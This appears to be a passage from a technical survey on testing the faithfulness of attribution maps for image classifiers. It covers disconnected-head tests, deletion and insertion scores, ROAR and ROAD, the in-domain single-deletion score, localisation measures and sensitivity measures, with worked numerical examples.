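The remaining approach keeps a trained network and real photographs but makes it impossible for part of the input to affect the output. It starts from the grid pointing game, the test with joined photographs that Rao and colleagues used to compare values of γ. If $P_i$ is the total positive attribution in photograph $i$ of an $n \times n$ grid, the score for a map that explains the class of that photograph is

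$$L_i = \frac{P_i}{P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_{n^2}} .$$

A map with the same score everywhere gets $1/n^2$, or ¼ on a 2 × 2 grid. The game relies on the assumption that the evidence for a class lies only in its own photograph, and the grid with two breeds of dog showed that this can be false.

*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* makes the assumption true with a construction called DiFull, short for "fully disconnected":

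1. Each of the four photographs goes through the convolutional layers separately, so no feature map mixes pixels from two of them.
2. The usual pooling over the whole grid disappears. Each photograph gets its own pooling step and its own copy of the classifier layers, called a head.
3. The method explains the output of one head, for instance the one for the top left photograph.

No path of connections leads from the other three photographs to that output. Replacing them with noise would not change the output, so any attribution they receive is wrong. The bottom right photograph has the same class as the top left one, to catch methods that highlight everything that resembles that class, whether or not it is connected to the head.

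Grad-CAM makes this mistake. Suppose a feature map has one position per photograph, with a value of 3 in the top left and bottom right and 0 elsewhere, and the head for the top left photograph gives the map a weight of 1. The derivative is 1 in the top left and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM averages this to ¼ and multiplies the whole map by it, so both corners get 0.75 and $L$ is 0.5. LayerCAM multiplies each position by its own derivative, so the top left gets 3, the bottom right gets 0, and $L$ is 1, a perfect score. In the experiments, Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM failed in the same way as Grad-CAM, since they too use one weight for the whole map.

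RISE also did poorly. The paper explains that pixels outside the right photograph share random masks with pixels inside it, so they receive credit too. More masks would not solve this, because RISE assigns the model's average output to a region that has no effect, as the earlier example with three segments showed. If the average output is 0.45 and the right photograph scores 0.7, then $L$ = 0.7 / (0.7 + 3 × 0.45) = 0.34, only a little above chance, although the map ranks the right photograph first. Subtracting the average output from every pixel's score would remove most of the problem.

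Gradient methods passed almost perfectly, because the derivative with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero. Occlusion did well for a similar reason, with small errors where its square overlaps two photographs. DiFull is therefore an easy test for these methods. In the ordinary grid game, when the same gradient methods explain the input pixels, they put positive attribution outside the right photograph nearly as often as inside it. Some of them match Grad-CAM when both explain the last convolutional layer. DiFull cannot show which pixels within the connected photograph matter, so a method can pass and still give a poor map.

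Some backward methods assign relevance to an input even when its gradient is zero. The modified VGG19 described earlier, in which two added neurons cancel each other, has the same kind of disconnected input, and the z⁺-rule of layer-wise relevance propagation assigned nearly all its relevance to that input. Yang and colleagues group DiFull with tests that rely on training labels, but DiFull's guarantee comes from the missing connections and would hold even if every label were wrong.

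The full cut is possible in any network that can process the photographs separately. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* used VGG11 and ResNet-18. In a vision transformer, each photograph would need its own CLS token and could not attend to the others, which amounts to running the network four times. Attention rollout would then pass trivially, for the same reason gradients do.

DiPart is a milder version of DiFull that sends the whole grid through the convolutions together and separates only the pooling and the heads. This is closer to how a network normally runs, but near the borders between photographs, a neighbouring photograph can still have some influence on a head. Results on DiPart and DiFull were very similar. DiPart works only if each position in the last feature maps depends on a limited part of the image. In a vision transformer, every patch can use information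 from every other patch from the first block, and EfficientNet computes its gates from averages over the whole image, so separate heads alone would not disconnect any head from the other photographs in either model.

### What a failure on an artificial task implies

Even if all these results are correct, a network that counts coloured pixels may have little in common with one that recognises dogs. Yang and Kim concede that success on BAM doesn't guarantee success on real photographs, but reply that a method that fails an easy test is also likely to fail harder ones. Zhang and colleagues formalise this idea by defining a method as faithful at level $\gamma$ for a class of models $\mathcal{F}$ if its faithfulness is at least $\gamma$ for every model in $\mathcal{F}$. A single model with a lower value therefore refutes the claim, but no number of successes can prove it.

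A method's failure on a hand-made network counters the claim that it works on all networks, but most users care about a narrower class. In the test with cancelling inputs, Integrated Gradients had an error of 0.175 on the hand-made network and only 0.060 on a network trained for the same task, although the trained network was less accurate. Lee and colleagues suggest that training spreads the cancellation over many neurons, so fewer gradients are exactly zero.

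A failure on a testbed is stronger evidence against a method when it can be traced to a step the method also performs on ordinary networks. Grad-CAM fails on DiFull because it averages derivatives that vary across spatial positions. The same error can occur in an unmodified VGG-16, but not at the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, where the derivatives are the same at every position.

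## Deletion and insertion tests on ordinary images

Ordinary photographs have no planted trigger or disconnected region, so the most popular tests of faithfulness alter the areas that an explanation map scores highly and measure how much the network's output changes. Most of these tests' problems come from the altered images.

### Pixel flipping

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, the 2015 paper that introduced the method, tested the method's pixel scores on images of handwritten digits. Nearly every pixel in these images is black or white, so each has an obvious opposite. The test flips pixels to their opposites in order of score and records the classifier's output as it does so. If the scores are right, flipping the highest-scored pixels should lower the output for the digit faster than flipping pixels with scores near zero.

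The paper also tested negative scores. It took images of a 3, computed maps for the class 8, and flipped the pixels that counted against an 8. Partway through, the classifier labeled the 3 as an 8. The same procedure was less successful at turning a 4 into a 9. The result was a noisy blob on top of a stick, and the classifier's output for 9 rose only moderately.

Because a pixel in a colour photograph has no natural opposite, *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) replaced small regions with random values. It also ran the test in reverse, replacing the least relevant regions first. If the map is good, the output should then stay almost unchanged for a long time. The score is the area between the two curves. The paper treats this area as a joint measure of the map, the output it explains and the replacement procedure, so any of them may cause a poor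 score.

### Deletion and insertion scores

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the two scores that most later work uses, in the same paper as RISE. The deletion score starts with the original image and removes pixels, highest-scored first. If $p_k$ is the model's probability for the class after step $k$ of $K$, the score is the area under the curve:

$$\mathrm{Deletion} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{p_{k-1}+p_k}{2}.$$

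A lower deletion score is better, because removing the right pixels should make the probability fall early. The insertion score uses the same formula but starts with every pixel replaced and restores the highest-scored pixels first, so a higher score is better. The following invented curves compare two maps for one image.

| Share of pixels removed or restored | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
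|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A, deletion | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Map B, deletion | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Map A, insertion | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| Map B, insertion | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.50 |

For map A, the deletion area is (0.45 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05) / 4 = 0.30. The deletion and insertion scores depend only on how the map ranks the pixels, so they stay the same if every value in the map is doubled or, when all values are positive, replaced by its square root.

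The usual deletion score removes the most relevant pixels first, so it goes through different images from insertion. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, derive an identity that gives the area under one curve from the area under the other, but their deletion formula removes the *least* relevant pixels first, which goes through the insertion images in reverse. The identity therefore doesn't show that the usual deletion score carries the same information as the insertion score.

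The difference between insertion and deletion matters when evidence is duplicated. Suppose either of two sheep is enough for the prediction, and a map ranks all of the first sheep above all of the second. The map scores well on insertion, because the probability jumps once the first sheep is visible, but poorly on deletion, because the probability stays high until both sheep are removed.

The two scores can rank methods in opposite orders. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, tested eleven existing methods on ResNet-50 with 3,000 ImageNet images. Integrated Gradients had the best deletion score (0.065, against 0.139 for Grad-CAM) and the worst insertion score (0.154, against 0.563 for Grad-CAM), probably because it gives high importance to many scattered single pixels. Removing these pixels quickly damages the whole image, but restoring them doesn't produce anything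 recognisable. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026), which tests models that outline objects, also found that insertion ranked methods differently from deletion and tended to favour broader maps.

### Settings that differ between papers

Petsiuk and colleagues replaced pixels differently for their two scores. For deletion, they set pixels to a constant instead of blurring them, because a good classifier can often guess the content of a small blurred region from its surroundings. For insertion, they started from a heavily blurred image. Restoring an oval patch of pixels on a plain canvas creates a sharp outline that a classifier might mistake for a balloon. Blurring reduces this problem, and it also gave every method a higher insertion score.

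Setting pixels to zero before normalising the image makes them black, but doing so afterwards, as Hesse and colleagues do, gives them the average colour of the training images.

Recent papers vary these choices further. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) fills removed pixels with the average colour for both scores and takes 100 steps. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages each score over black, average-colour and blurred fills. Gevaert and colleagues record the logit instead of the probability, and they stop after removing 15 per cent of the pixels, as the 2015 test on photographs did, to limit how unfamiliar the images become. Deletion scores therefore can't be compared between papers that make different choices.

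The usual step of 1 per cent is 502 pixels in a 224 × 224 image. In much larger images, the relevant evidence may cover less than 0.01 per cent of the area. The first step could then remove all of it, and the test could not distinguish a precise map from a rough one. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* therefore uses logarithmically spaced steps for these images.

### Infidelity

Deletion and insertion ignore the size of the scores. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, tests it directly. It makes many changes $I$ to the input $x$, uses the scores $\phi$ to predict the effect of each on the output $f$, and averages the squared error:

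$$\mathrm{Infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^{\top}\phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big].$$

We can code each segment of the two-segment image used earlier to compare LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion as 1 if visible and 0 if hidden. The predicted fall in the model's output is then the sum of the hidden segments' scores.

| Hidden | Actual fall | Predicted by KernelSHAP (0.5, 0.3) | Predicted by occlusion (0.6, 0.4) |
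|---|---|---|---|
| First segment | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Second segment | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

KernelSHAP has an average infidelity of 0.007 over the three changes, and occlusion has 0.013. If the tester hides only one segment at a time, occlusion has an infidelity of 0 and KernelSHAP has 0.01. Even on this simple model, which method does better depends on the changes used.

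The formula also assumes that an attribution score measures sensitivity. Suppose a model outputs 3*a* + *b*, with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.9. The weights 3 and 1 predict every change in the output exactly. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline instead returns the contributions 0.3 and 0.9, which the tester must divide by the feature values to get the same predictions. Sensitivity-N avoids part of this problem by correlating predicted and actual changes instead of comparing their sizes.

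### Altered images unlike the training data

When a network's output falls after someone blacks out a region, the cause may be the missing evidence or the black region itself, which can make the image unlike those the network was trained on. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) measured how much this problem affects the rankings of attribution methods. They scored 14,000 attribution maps for a ResNet-50 with 11 different fills, including noise, constant colours, shuffled pixels and fills that keep some of the image's frequencies. The deletion rankings changed greatly from one fill to another, so a researcher could pick a fill that favours a particular method. The deletion rankings were similarly unstable for a vision transformer.

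The insertion ranking on ResNet-50 hardly depended on the fill. Picard and colleagues also measured how far each altered image was from the nearest training image in the network's feature space. About 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, while most of the deletion score came from images close to it. They argue that insertion mainly rewards maps that bring the image close to the training data in a few steps, whatever the fill. If so, the ranking's stability is weak evidence of faithfulness.

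They also offer a proof that the best method depends on the fill even for a linear model. The part about noise has the order backwards. They claim that when removal adds random noise between 0 and 1, changing the features with the largest weights first gives the lowest deletion score. In the model 3*a* + *b*, however, the noise raises the output by 1.5 on average when added to *a* and by 0.5 when added to *b*, so changing *b* first gives the lowest score. Gradient saliency puts *a* first.

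The best order for deleting features depends on the fill value, even in a linear model. Replacing feature $x_i$ with a fill value $r_i$ lowers the model's output by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, so the features with the largest products should be deleted first. Suppose features *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.9 have weights 3 and 1. With a fill of 0, the products are 0.3 and 0.9, so *b* should go first. With a fill of −1, a dark tone in a normalised image, they are 3.3 and 1.9, so *a* should go first. Integrated Gradients returns these products when its baseline is the fill value. A test that fills with zeros therefore favours methods that measure contributions from zero, at least on nearly linear models.

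Picard and colleagues found a trade-off in which fills that removed more information, measured by the fall in the logits, also moved the image further from the training data. Many fills carry information of their own, since the network confidently predicted some class even when the fill covered the whole image.

Inpainting does not solve this. Suppose a network recognises huskies by the snow around them. If a test removes the snow and fills the gap with an inpainting model, the model paints snow again, so the network's output stays high and a map that correctly highlights the snow scores badly. Picard and colleagues instead construct a fill for each network, an image that brings the activations before the last layer as close to zero as possible. It gave a better trade-off than the other fills, which is a reason to try it but doesn't show that the resulting ranking is right. A patch of this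 image pasted into a photograph also still has visible edges.

Removing regions in a random order is a useful control for the same problem. *endoExplain* (2026) removed the regions that five class activation mapping methods marked in colonoscopy images. On 172 images with high model scores, this lowered the logit by an average of 0.52 to 1.69, depending on the method, while removing random regions lowered it by 1.91. Without the random control, the drops for the five methods would look like evidence of faithfulness. On the full set of 1,000 images, four of the five methods raised the average logit, while random removal lowered it by 0.56.

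Symmetric relevance gain (SRG), proposed in 2024 as another remedy, is the insertion score minus the deletion score. This is essentially the area between two curves introduced in 2015. Its developers found that SRG made rankings more consistent across fills. Picard and colleagues repeated the comparison with 12 methods and 10 fills and found SRG as unstable as the scores it combines. They suggest that the earlier test lacked fills that remove a lot of information.

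### Why confidence scores cannot compare models

Deletion and insertion scores also depend on the model's calibration, or how well its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a two-class model's winning logit leads by 3 at first, then by 2, 1 and 0 as a test removes the top-scored pixels in three steps. The probabilities are 0.95, 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50, and the deletion score is 0.78. Doubling all the model's logits changes neither its predicted classes nor the map's ranking of the pixels, but the probabilities become 1.00, 0.98, 0.88 and 0.50, and the score worsens to 0.87. Measuring logits instead of probabilities wouldn't help, because the area under the logit curve would double.

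This makes comparisons between architectures hard to read. Petsiuk and colleagues report the following scores.

| Method | Deletion, ResNet-50 | Deletion, VGG-16 | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Insertion, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.098 | 0.727 | 0.666 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.101 | 0.694 | 0.617 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.109 | 0.677 | 0.615 |
| Occlusion | 0.142 | 0.116 | 0.662 | 0.592 |

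The insertion scores are better for ResNet-50, but the deletion scores are worse for all four methods. They nevertheless write that the values are better for ResNet-50 and that this makes sense because it is the better classifier. A network that is simply more confident on partly visible images would get better insertion scores and worse deletion scores, so the table gives no reason to think that explanations of either network are more faithful. Comparisons between methods within a column don't have this problem.

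### ROAR and ROAD

If altered images are unfamiliar to the network, one can train it on them. ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", was the first widely known test to do so. Hooker and colleagues introduced it in 2018:

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-scored pixels, say 30 per cent of them, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network on the altered training images.
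4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The larger the loss of accuracy, the better the map.

ROAR trains a new network on images with blanked-out regions, so such regions are no longer unfamiliar to the network. But it needs a separate network for each combination of method and share of removed pixels. Comparing ten methods at five levels takes fifty training runs, and each method is evaluated on different networks.

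Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their benchmark because they think it measures something else. A retrained network can use evidence that the original ignored. For the classifier that recognised horses by a watermark, a faithful map marks the watermark, and ROAR removes it from every image. The new network learns to recognise the horses themselves, so accuracy barely falls and the faithful map gets a poor score. ROAR identifies pixels whose information a retrained network could not replace, which is a property of the data rather than of the original network.

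Retraining also creates a new kind of evidence. If a map outlines a dog perfectly, blanking out the top-scored pixels leaves a dog-shaped hole, and the new network can learn to read the silhouette. Accuracy then stays high because the map was good. In terms of information theory, the mask $M$ reveals something about the class $C$ whenever their mutual information

$$I(C; M) = H(C) - H(C \mid M)$$

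is above zero, where $H$ measures uncertainty. With two equally common classes, one whose masks are always round and one whose masks are always long, the mask alone provides one bit, which is enough to identify the class every time.

Rong and colleagues analysed this leakage in 2022 and proposed ROAD, "remove and debias". It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which hides the outline of the removed area. ROAD also skips the retraining, so all methods are tested on the original network and the test needs much less computation. However, a smooth fill removes less information. Petsiuk and colleagues had avoided blurring in their deletion test because classifiers can fill in missing details from the surroundings, and a weighted average of neighbours leaves similar clues.

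### The in-domain single-deletion score

Hesse and colleagues designed the in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS) to avoid unfamiliar images, leakage and dependence on calibration. They divide each image into a fixed grid of 4 × 4 patches and remove one patch at a time.

Before the test, they fine-tune the network for 30 epochs on ImageNet images, half of them intact and half with one random patch replaced by zeros. This even split matches the test, which compares the intact image with each of its 16 altered versions. Because the patch is chosen at random, its position is uninformative about the class. They use the same fine-tuned network for every attribution method.

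For image $n$ with class $c$, let $\Delta_{nm}$ be the fall in the logit when patch $m$ is missing, and let $a_{nm}$ be the sum of the attribution scores inside that patch:

$$\Delta_{nm} = S_c(x_n) - S_c(x_n^{(m)}), \qquad \mathrm{IDSDS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} r\big((a_{n1},\dots,a_{nP}),\,(\Delta_{n1},\dots,\Delta_{nP})\big),$$

where $x_n^{(m)}$ is the image without patch $m$, $P$ is the number of patches and $r$ is Spearman's rank correlation. Four patches are enough to see how it works.

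| Patch | Fall in logit | Rank | Attribution | Rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 2 | 0.2 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | −0.2 | 4 | 0.1 | 4 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so the correlation is

$$r = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{4 \times (4^2 - 1)} = 0.8.$$

The map swaps the ranks of patches 2 and 3 but ranks the others correctly. Doubling the network's logits would double every fall but leave the ranks unchanged, so overconfidence doesn't affect the score, and different networks can be compared.

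### Which methods scored highest on ResNet-50

Hesse and colleagues scored 23 methods. Two need a transformer, and the other 21 are 19 post-hoc methods on ResNet-50 and two networks with built-in explanations. The table gives a selection. The middle column shows the same test on the original network, without fine-tuning, and the last column shows a conventional test that removes patches cumulatively. Higher scores are better in every column.

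| Method | IDSDS | Without fine-tuning | Cumulative removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, random-noise baseline | 0.255 | 0.261 | 0.198 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.236 | 0.342 | 0.537 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.213 | 0.319 | 0.528 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.196 | 0.208 | 0.162 |
| RISE | 0.131 | 0.192 | 0.480 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.127 | 0.183 | 0.196 |
| Input × gradient | 0.070 | 0.056 | 0.124 |
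| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.049 | 0.090 | 0.224 |

Grad-CAM clearly ranks first in both tests that use images unfamiliar to the network, but not when the network has been trained on images with missing patches. Part of its usual advantage may therefore come from how networks react to blanked-out regions. The rankings with and without fine-tuning are still similar overall, with a correlation of 0.89.

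The noise baseline surprisingly outperformed the zero baseline, even though the test fills patches with zeros. On a linear model, the zero baseline would predict every fall exactly. SmoothGrad lowered the score of every method that Hesse and colleagues combined it with, which agrees with Hooker and colleagues' results using ROAR.

All the post-hoc scores are low. Two unrelated rankings of the 16 patches in a single image would often have a correlation of 0.25 by chance. The average over 50,000 images is precise, so the differences between methods are real, but even the best method predicts the order of the patches poorly on any one image. Some of this error may be harmless, because removing a patch of plain background hardly changes the logit. The order among several such patches therefore means little, but the correlation gives it as much weight as the order among the important patches.

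BagNet-33, a network that is explainable by design, scored 0.797. It evaluates squares of 33 × 33 pixels separately and averages the evidence. Removing one patch changes only the squares that overlap it, so adding up the evidence in a patch comes close to predicting the fall in the network's output. The score is high because the network's behaviour is close to a sum of local parts, but this design lowers accuracy to 68 per cent after fine-tuning, against 77 per cent for ResNet-50. B-cos ResNet-50, the other network with built-in explanations, scored 0.314 at 76 per cent accuracy. IDSDS results also differ between architectures, as discussed in a later section.

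### Signed and absolute scores

Earlier work had found that taking absolute values improves attribution maps. Under IDSDS, however, doing so lowered the score of the best post-hoc method from 0.255 to 0.125 and that of Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline from 0.196 to 0.111. Only weak methods such as input times gradient improved.

Hesse and colleagues traced the conflict to the usual cumulative test, which uses the map computed for the intact image even after most of the image has been removed. When they recomputed the map after every removal, the signed versions of Integrated Gradients and input times gradient did best in the cumulative test too. They suggest that the sign matters for small changes to an image and the magnitude for large ones.

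Another, simpler reason is probably that IDSDS adds up the scores within each patch. If two pixels contribute 3 and −2, removing both lowers the output by 1, which matches the signed sum but not the absolute sum of 5. This favours signed scores for predicting the effect of removing a region, and it counts against benchmarks that take absolute values of every map.

Nearly every method also scored lower when used to explain the probability instead of the logit. This result is less informative because the test measures drops in the logit, which favors maps of the logit.

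### How stable the score is, and what it leaves out

The ranking of methods changed little when Hesse and colleagues varied the test. Rankings with 4 and 16 patches had a correlation of 0.93, and those with 16 and 64 patches had a correlation of 0.90, though with 64 patches most scores shrank to between 0 and 0.06. The rankings obtained with zeros had a correlation of 0.99 with those obtained when random noise replaced the zeros, and 0.96 when a blurred image did. Five fine-tuning runs with different random seeds gave almost identical rankings (correlations of 0.996 or higher).

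The stability across fills contrasts with the unstable deletion rankings that Picard and colleagues found. Fine-tuning is one plausible reason, since Hesse and colleagues fine-tuned the network separately for each fill. But they tried only three fills and removed one patch at a time, so it is unclear how much of the added stability comes from fine-tuning.

After fine-tuning, the test evaluates explanations of an altered network. Accuracy on intact images rose slightly, from 76.1 to 76.9 per cent, and the probabilities for the correct class differed from the original network's by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16. That comparison is lenient, however, because ResNet-50 and VGG-16 have different architectures. Fine-tuning raised accuracy with the most damaging patch missing from 42 to 54 per cent. It therefore had its largest effect on the network's response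 to missing patches, which is what the test measures. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 also took about seven hours.

The test's other limits come from removing one patch at a time. A patch in a 224-pixel image is 56 pixels wide, and the test doesn't measure where the scores fall inside it. If an image shows two sheep and either is enough to keep the logit up, removing one doesn't lower it, so the test treats both as irrelevant and penalises a map that marks them. Hesse and colleagues accept this because any explanation simplifies the network, and no simplification is uniquely correct.

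Because of that choice, an occlusion test with the same grid and fill computes exactly the quantity that IDSDS treats as ground truth, so it would score a perfect 1.0. Hesse and colleagues did not evaluate occlusion. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026), which reuses IDSDS on three architectures, confirms that the single-removal effects it stores are identical to the benchmark's target. IDSDS thus ranks methods by how well they approximate occlusion on a coarse grid, and the ranking is most useful for methods that need less computation or give finer-grained attributions than occlusion.

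### Maps optimised for the test

If a score defines a good map, one can search for the map with the best score, as Zhang and McMillan did for insertion. Their optimiser adjusts a nested series of masks to make the network's output as high as possible at every share of visible pixels. On ResNet-50, the optimised maps had an insertion score of 0.849, while the best of the eleven existing methods reached 0.566. However, the optimised maps had a deletion score of 0.207, worse than any other method's.

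Two further checks suggest that these maps don't show what the network used. The first runs the same optimiser on a black image, with an arbitrary class as the target. ResNet-50 predicted the target class in 97 per cent of cases, although the mask had created the only pattern in the image. This resembles the leakage in ROAR, except that here the shape of the mask changes the prediction of a network that was not trained on such masks.

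In the second check, Zhang and McMillan switch off enough of the channels that supported the original prediction to halve its probability, then repeat the insertion test. On ResNet-50, existing methods kept between 38 and 46 per cent of their insertion score. The optimised maps kept 82 per cent, so they had produced the same output largely through other channels. The check works less well on transformers. On DeiT-Small, the optimised maps kept 45 per cent and AttnLRP kept 47 per cent.

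When Zhang and McMillan blocked every optimisation step that would activate neurons silent on the original image, the insertion score fell to 0.626, still higher than that of any existing method. The deletion score improved to 0.093, and the black image produced the requested class in only 0.1 per cent of cases. Optimising for the test can therefore still be worthwhile, but a high insertion score is evidence of faithfulness only after a check of this kind.

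Others train neural networks to produce high-scoring maps directly. *Learn to Rank* trains on a differentiable version of the deletion and insertion scores. Møller and colleagues train a network called Ra-NEM to maximise the insertion area, and it produces a map for a new image in a single pass. They report that its maps also score well on stability, and that randomising the explained network's weights changes the maps. The randomisation result cannot rule out masks that fool the network, because a mask tuned to exploit particular weights would also change with them.

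## Tests of localisation, stability, simplicity and dependence on the model

Removal tests measure how the model's output changes when parts of the image are removed. Other tests assess the attribution map itself: whether its high scores fall on the object, how much it changes when the image changes slightly, how concentrated it is, and whether it depends on the trained weights. Most of these tests are easy to run, but their scores also depend on whether the map consists of single pixels, segments or a coarse grid.

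### The pointing game and mask overlap

The pointing game checks whether a map's highest-scored pixel lies on the object. If $a_n(p)$ is the score of pixel $p$ in image $n$ and $M_n$ is the set of pixels inside the object's outline, the result over $N$ images is

$$\mathrm{PG} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_p a_n(p) \in M_n\Big].$$

Everything except the peak is irrelevant to this score. (The grid pointing game, despite its name, measures a share of the attribution.) Mask overlap uses the whole map and measures how much of the attribution falls inside the outline:

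$$\mathrm{Overlap} = \frac{\sum_{p \in M} |a(p)|}{\sum_{p} |a(p)|}.$$

If a localisation test uses absolute attribution values, strong evidence against the class counts as good localisation when it lies on the object. A map with the same value everywhere gets a localisation score equal to the fraction of the image the object covers, so large objects make every method look better.

A coarse grid hardly affects the pointing game but limits mask overlap. In the earlier example, a 10 × 10 pixel object activates a single ResNet-50 cell. If the object is at the centre of the cell, the pointing game records a hit, but only 8 per cent of the enlarged score falls inside the object's outline. The share would be 28 per cent on a 14 × 14 grid and could reach 100 per cent with a pixel map.

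Segments have the opposite effect, because all the pixels in LIME's or KernelSHAP's top segment share the highest score. Quantus counts a hit if any of these tied pixels lies on the object, so a segment of 1,000 pixels gets full credit even if only ten of them do. This rule also raises the hit rate of randomly chosen segments. A square object 64 pixels wide covers 8 per cent of a 224-pixel-square image, so a random pixel has an 8 per cent chance of hitting it. If the image is divided into 32-pixel blocks that don't line up with the object, 9 of the 49 blocks touch it, so a random block has an 18 per cent chance.

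*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) measured this advantage on 565 ImageNet images. It repeated the pointing game with one pixel drawn at random from those tied for the maximum, and again after averaging every map over blocks of 16 × 16 pixels.

| Network | Method | Any tied pixel counts | One pixel drawn | 16 × 16 averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | KernelSHAP | 0.961 | 0.833 | 0.903 |
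| ViT-B/16 | LIME | 0.897 | 0.693 | 0.786 |
| ViT-B/16 | Chefer and colleagues | 0.878 | 0.784 | 0.878 |
| ViT-B/16 | LRP with the γ-rule | 0.873 | 0.873 | 0.968 |
| ResNet-50 | KernelSHAP | 0.965 | 0.825 | 0.912 |
| ResNet-50 | LIME | 0.926 | 0.729 | 0.844 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 0.873 | 0.862 | 0.959 |
| ResNet-50 | LRP with the γ-rule | 0.842 | 0.842 | 0.958 |

Sampling one pixel removed most of the advantage of LIME and KernelSHAP, and neither then ranked first on any of the three networks tested (the third was VGG-16). The method of Chefer and colleagues also did worse, because its scores are constant within each patch of 256 pixels. Averaging over blocks isn't neutral either, because it smooths out isolated bright pixels, which raised SmoothGrad's score on ViT-B/16 from 0.706 to 0.835. The one-pixel version seems most faithful to the original question, but the averaged version is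 more useful to someone who only wants to know which part of the image to look at.

### Background as legitimate evidence

Both measures are based on the assumption that a good map covers the object, but using the surroundings often makes a model more accurate. Suppose a blurred shape is 3 times as likely to appear in a photograph of a ship as in one of a lorry, and water around the shape is 20 times as likely. If the two clues are independent within each class, they add ln 3 ≈ 1.1 and ln 20 ≈ 3.0 to the log-odds in favour of a ship. A classifier that ignored the water would make more mistakes, yet because the water supplies 73 per cent of the evidence, a faithful map would have an overlap of only about 0.27 with the ship.

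Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) argue in *Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods Without Ground Truth* that nobody should assume a network reasons as people do. They propose comparing maps with sampled Shapley values instead of human annotations, but this replaces the annotator's opinion with a particular definition of importance.

*Playing the Network Backward* varies the temperature τ of the sharpened αβ-rule in one sweep on ViT-B/16. Lowering τ from 0.7 to 0.3 raised mask overlap from 0.549 to 0.705, but worsened the pixel-removal score from 6.78 to 7.60 (lower is better). Both scores were worse at τ = 1 than at 0.7. The rule therefore put more relevance on the object at τ = 0.3, but better identified the pixels the output depended on at τ = 0.7.

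The label can also cause a mismatch, because PASCAL VOC has a class for horses, whereas ImageNet has only a narrower one, sorrel, which is a coat colour. The paper therefore explains the sorrel logit for VOC photographs of horses and compares the map with the horse's outline. If the horse is grey, the network may have little evidence of sorrel for the map to show.

### Maximum sensitivity

Maximum sensitivity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019 together with infidelity, is the largest change in a map that a small change $\delta$ in the input can produce:

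$$\mathrm{Sens}_{\max}(x) = \max_{\|\delta\| \le r} \big\|\Phi(x+\delta) - \Phi(x)\big\|,$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the map for input $x$ and $r$ limits the size of the change. Lower is better. A related measure, the local Lipschitz estimate, divides the change in the map by the size of $\delta$.

Maximum sensitivity favours some definitions of importance over others, even when the resulting maps describe the model exactly. For the model 3*a* + *b*, the gradient is (3, 1) at every input, so its maximum sensitivity is zero and it counts as perfectly robust. The contributions relative to a baseline of zero are 3*a* and *b*, which change with the input, so their maximum sensitivity is 0.3 when $r = 0.1$.

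Smooth maps also have an advantage. If the scores of single pixels fluctuate independently, averaging them over a cell of 32 × 32 pixels makes the fluctuations 32 times smaller. On ResNet-50, *Playing the Network Backward* reports a maximum sensitivity of 0.292 for Grad-CAM and 1.448 for gradient saliency. On ViT-B/16, attention rollout was among the most stable methods, at 0.208, but its maps were poor guides to what affected the output. Its pixel-removal score was 8.06, hardly better than the 8.08 of gradient saliency and far behind AttnLRP's 6.43.

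Sensitivity also depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score doubles the sensitivity. The 2026 paper divides each map by its largest absolute score before comparing maps. In the LATEC benchmark of Klein and colleagues, Integrated Gradients ranks first and Grad-CAM twelfth of 17 methods for maximum sensitivity on images. The 2026 paper, however, measured 1.203 for Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50, about four times Grad-CAM's value. Different scaling may be one reason, though the two studies also use different images and settings.

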